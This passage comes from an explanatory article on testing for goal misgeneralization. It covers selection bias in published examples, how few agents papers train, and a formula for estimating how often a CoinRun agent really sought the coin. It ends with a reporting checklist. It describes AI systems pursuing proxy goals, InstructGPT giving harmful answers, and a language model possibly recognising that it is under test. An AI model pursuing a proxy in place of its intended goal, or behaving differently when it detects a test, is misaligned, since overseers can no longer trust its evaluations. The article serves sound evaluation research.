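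The group also dropped many ideas. For example, they suspected that a model that had summarised news articles might learn to state real-world facts, and then invent some when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but Shah's overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it competently pursued a wrong goal. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a paper about wrong goals, but published examples probably make the line between the two failures look clearer than it usually is.

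Two of the group's examples, the agent that followed its partner and InstructGPT's harmful answers, came from systems built for other purposes, so no one had to induce the failures. They are still not a random sample, since people are more likely to notice and report striking behaviour.

Researchers can limit this problem by settling on a design, then training new agents on it and reporting how many designs they tried first. It also helps if other groups repeat the experiment. Two other groups have reproduced the CoinRun failure, so it is unlikely to be a chance result.

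### Few agents, and averages that hide differences

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across "multiple" random seeds, but they don't say how many. The number matters because each training run can produce a different goal. Even if ten agents all pursue the coin, up to about 26% of agents trained the same way could have another goal (at 95% confidence).

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. If the true frequency of their rarest kind of agent is one in 512, a group that trained 100 agents would miss it about 82% of the time.

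Testing one agent on more levels doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show what the next training run would produce.

Averages can also hide differences between agents, as with the shields in Monster Gridworld. If ten CoinRun agents take the coin in 60% of runs on average, each agent may take it in 60% of its runs, or two may always take it while the other eight take it by accident in half of theirs. Publishing each agent's result would show which is the case.

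### Estimating how often the agent sought the coin

Accidental collection can be taken into account with a simple calculation. Suppose an agent takes a moved coin in 60% of the runs in which it doesn't die. When the coin is invisible, the same agent takes it in 50% of such runs. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent sought the coin. If it always succeeds when it seeks the coin, and otherwise takes it at the accidental rate, then

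$$s + (1-s)\times 0.5 = 0.6, \qquad s = 0.2$$

So the agent sought the coin in 20% of these runs, although it took it in 60%. For a collection rate c and an accidental rate a, the general formula is

$$s = \frac{c-a}{1-a}$$

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. In each row of the table, the agent still takes the coin in about 60% of the runs it survives.

| Assumption | Share of runs in which the agent sought the coin |
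|---|---|
| As above | 20% |
| The accidental rate is 55%, not 50% | 11% |
| The agent gets the coin in only 80% of the runs in which it seeks it | 33% |
| The agent dies in 40% of the runs in which it seeks the coin, and never otherwise | 30% |

The last row shows how leaving out deaths can distort the estimate. Suppose the agent seeks the coin in 300 of 1,000 runs and dies in 120 of those. It takes the coin in the other 180, and takes it by accident in 350 of the 700 runs in which it ignores the coin. That makes 530 coins in 880 surviving runs, or 60%. The formula would then give about 20%, although the agent sought the coin in 30% of all runs. Seeking coins may well be more dangerous than ignoring them, so a tester should always report deaths.

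The calculation also assumes that the agent either seeks the coin or ignores it. An agent weakly attracted to coins, which takes only those close by, could produce the same numbers. So could an agent that sometimes avoids coins, if it sought them more often in other runs.

Sampling error also makes s uncertain. With 1,000 surviving runs in each condition, the 95% range for s is about 12% to 28%. With 100 in each, the range includes zero, so the tester couldn't rule out that the agent never sought the coin.

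### A checklist for building and reporting a test

- Before running the test, write down the intended goal, the suspected proxies and what would count as pursuing each.
- Check that the agent is skilled on new levels of the kind it trained on.
- Run the editing program with the object in its usual place, to catch accidental changes.
- Remove unsolvable levels or report how well a reference agent does on them, and keep route lengths similar where possible.
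- On the same test levels, record the score for the intended goal, the score for the proxy and the number of runs that ended in death or got stuck.
- Measure the accidental collection rate with the same agent, for instance by making the object invisible.
- Check separately whether the agent can recognise the object in its new place.
- For a language model, try several wordings of the goal and look for signs that it recognises the test.
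- Report how many designs were tried and how many agents were trained, with a result for each agent.
- State what a "low" score is measured against, such as the best possible score or the accidental collection rate.
- Publish the level generator, because written descriptions can go wrong. In its account of Langosco and colleagues' colour and shape test, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* swaps the line and the gem.
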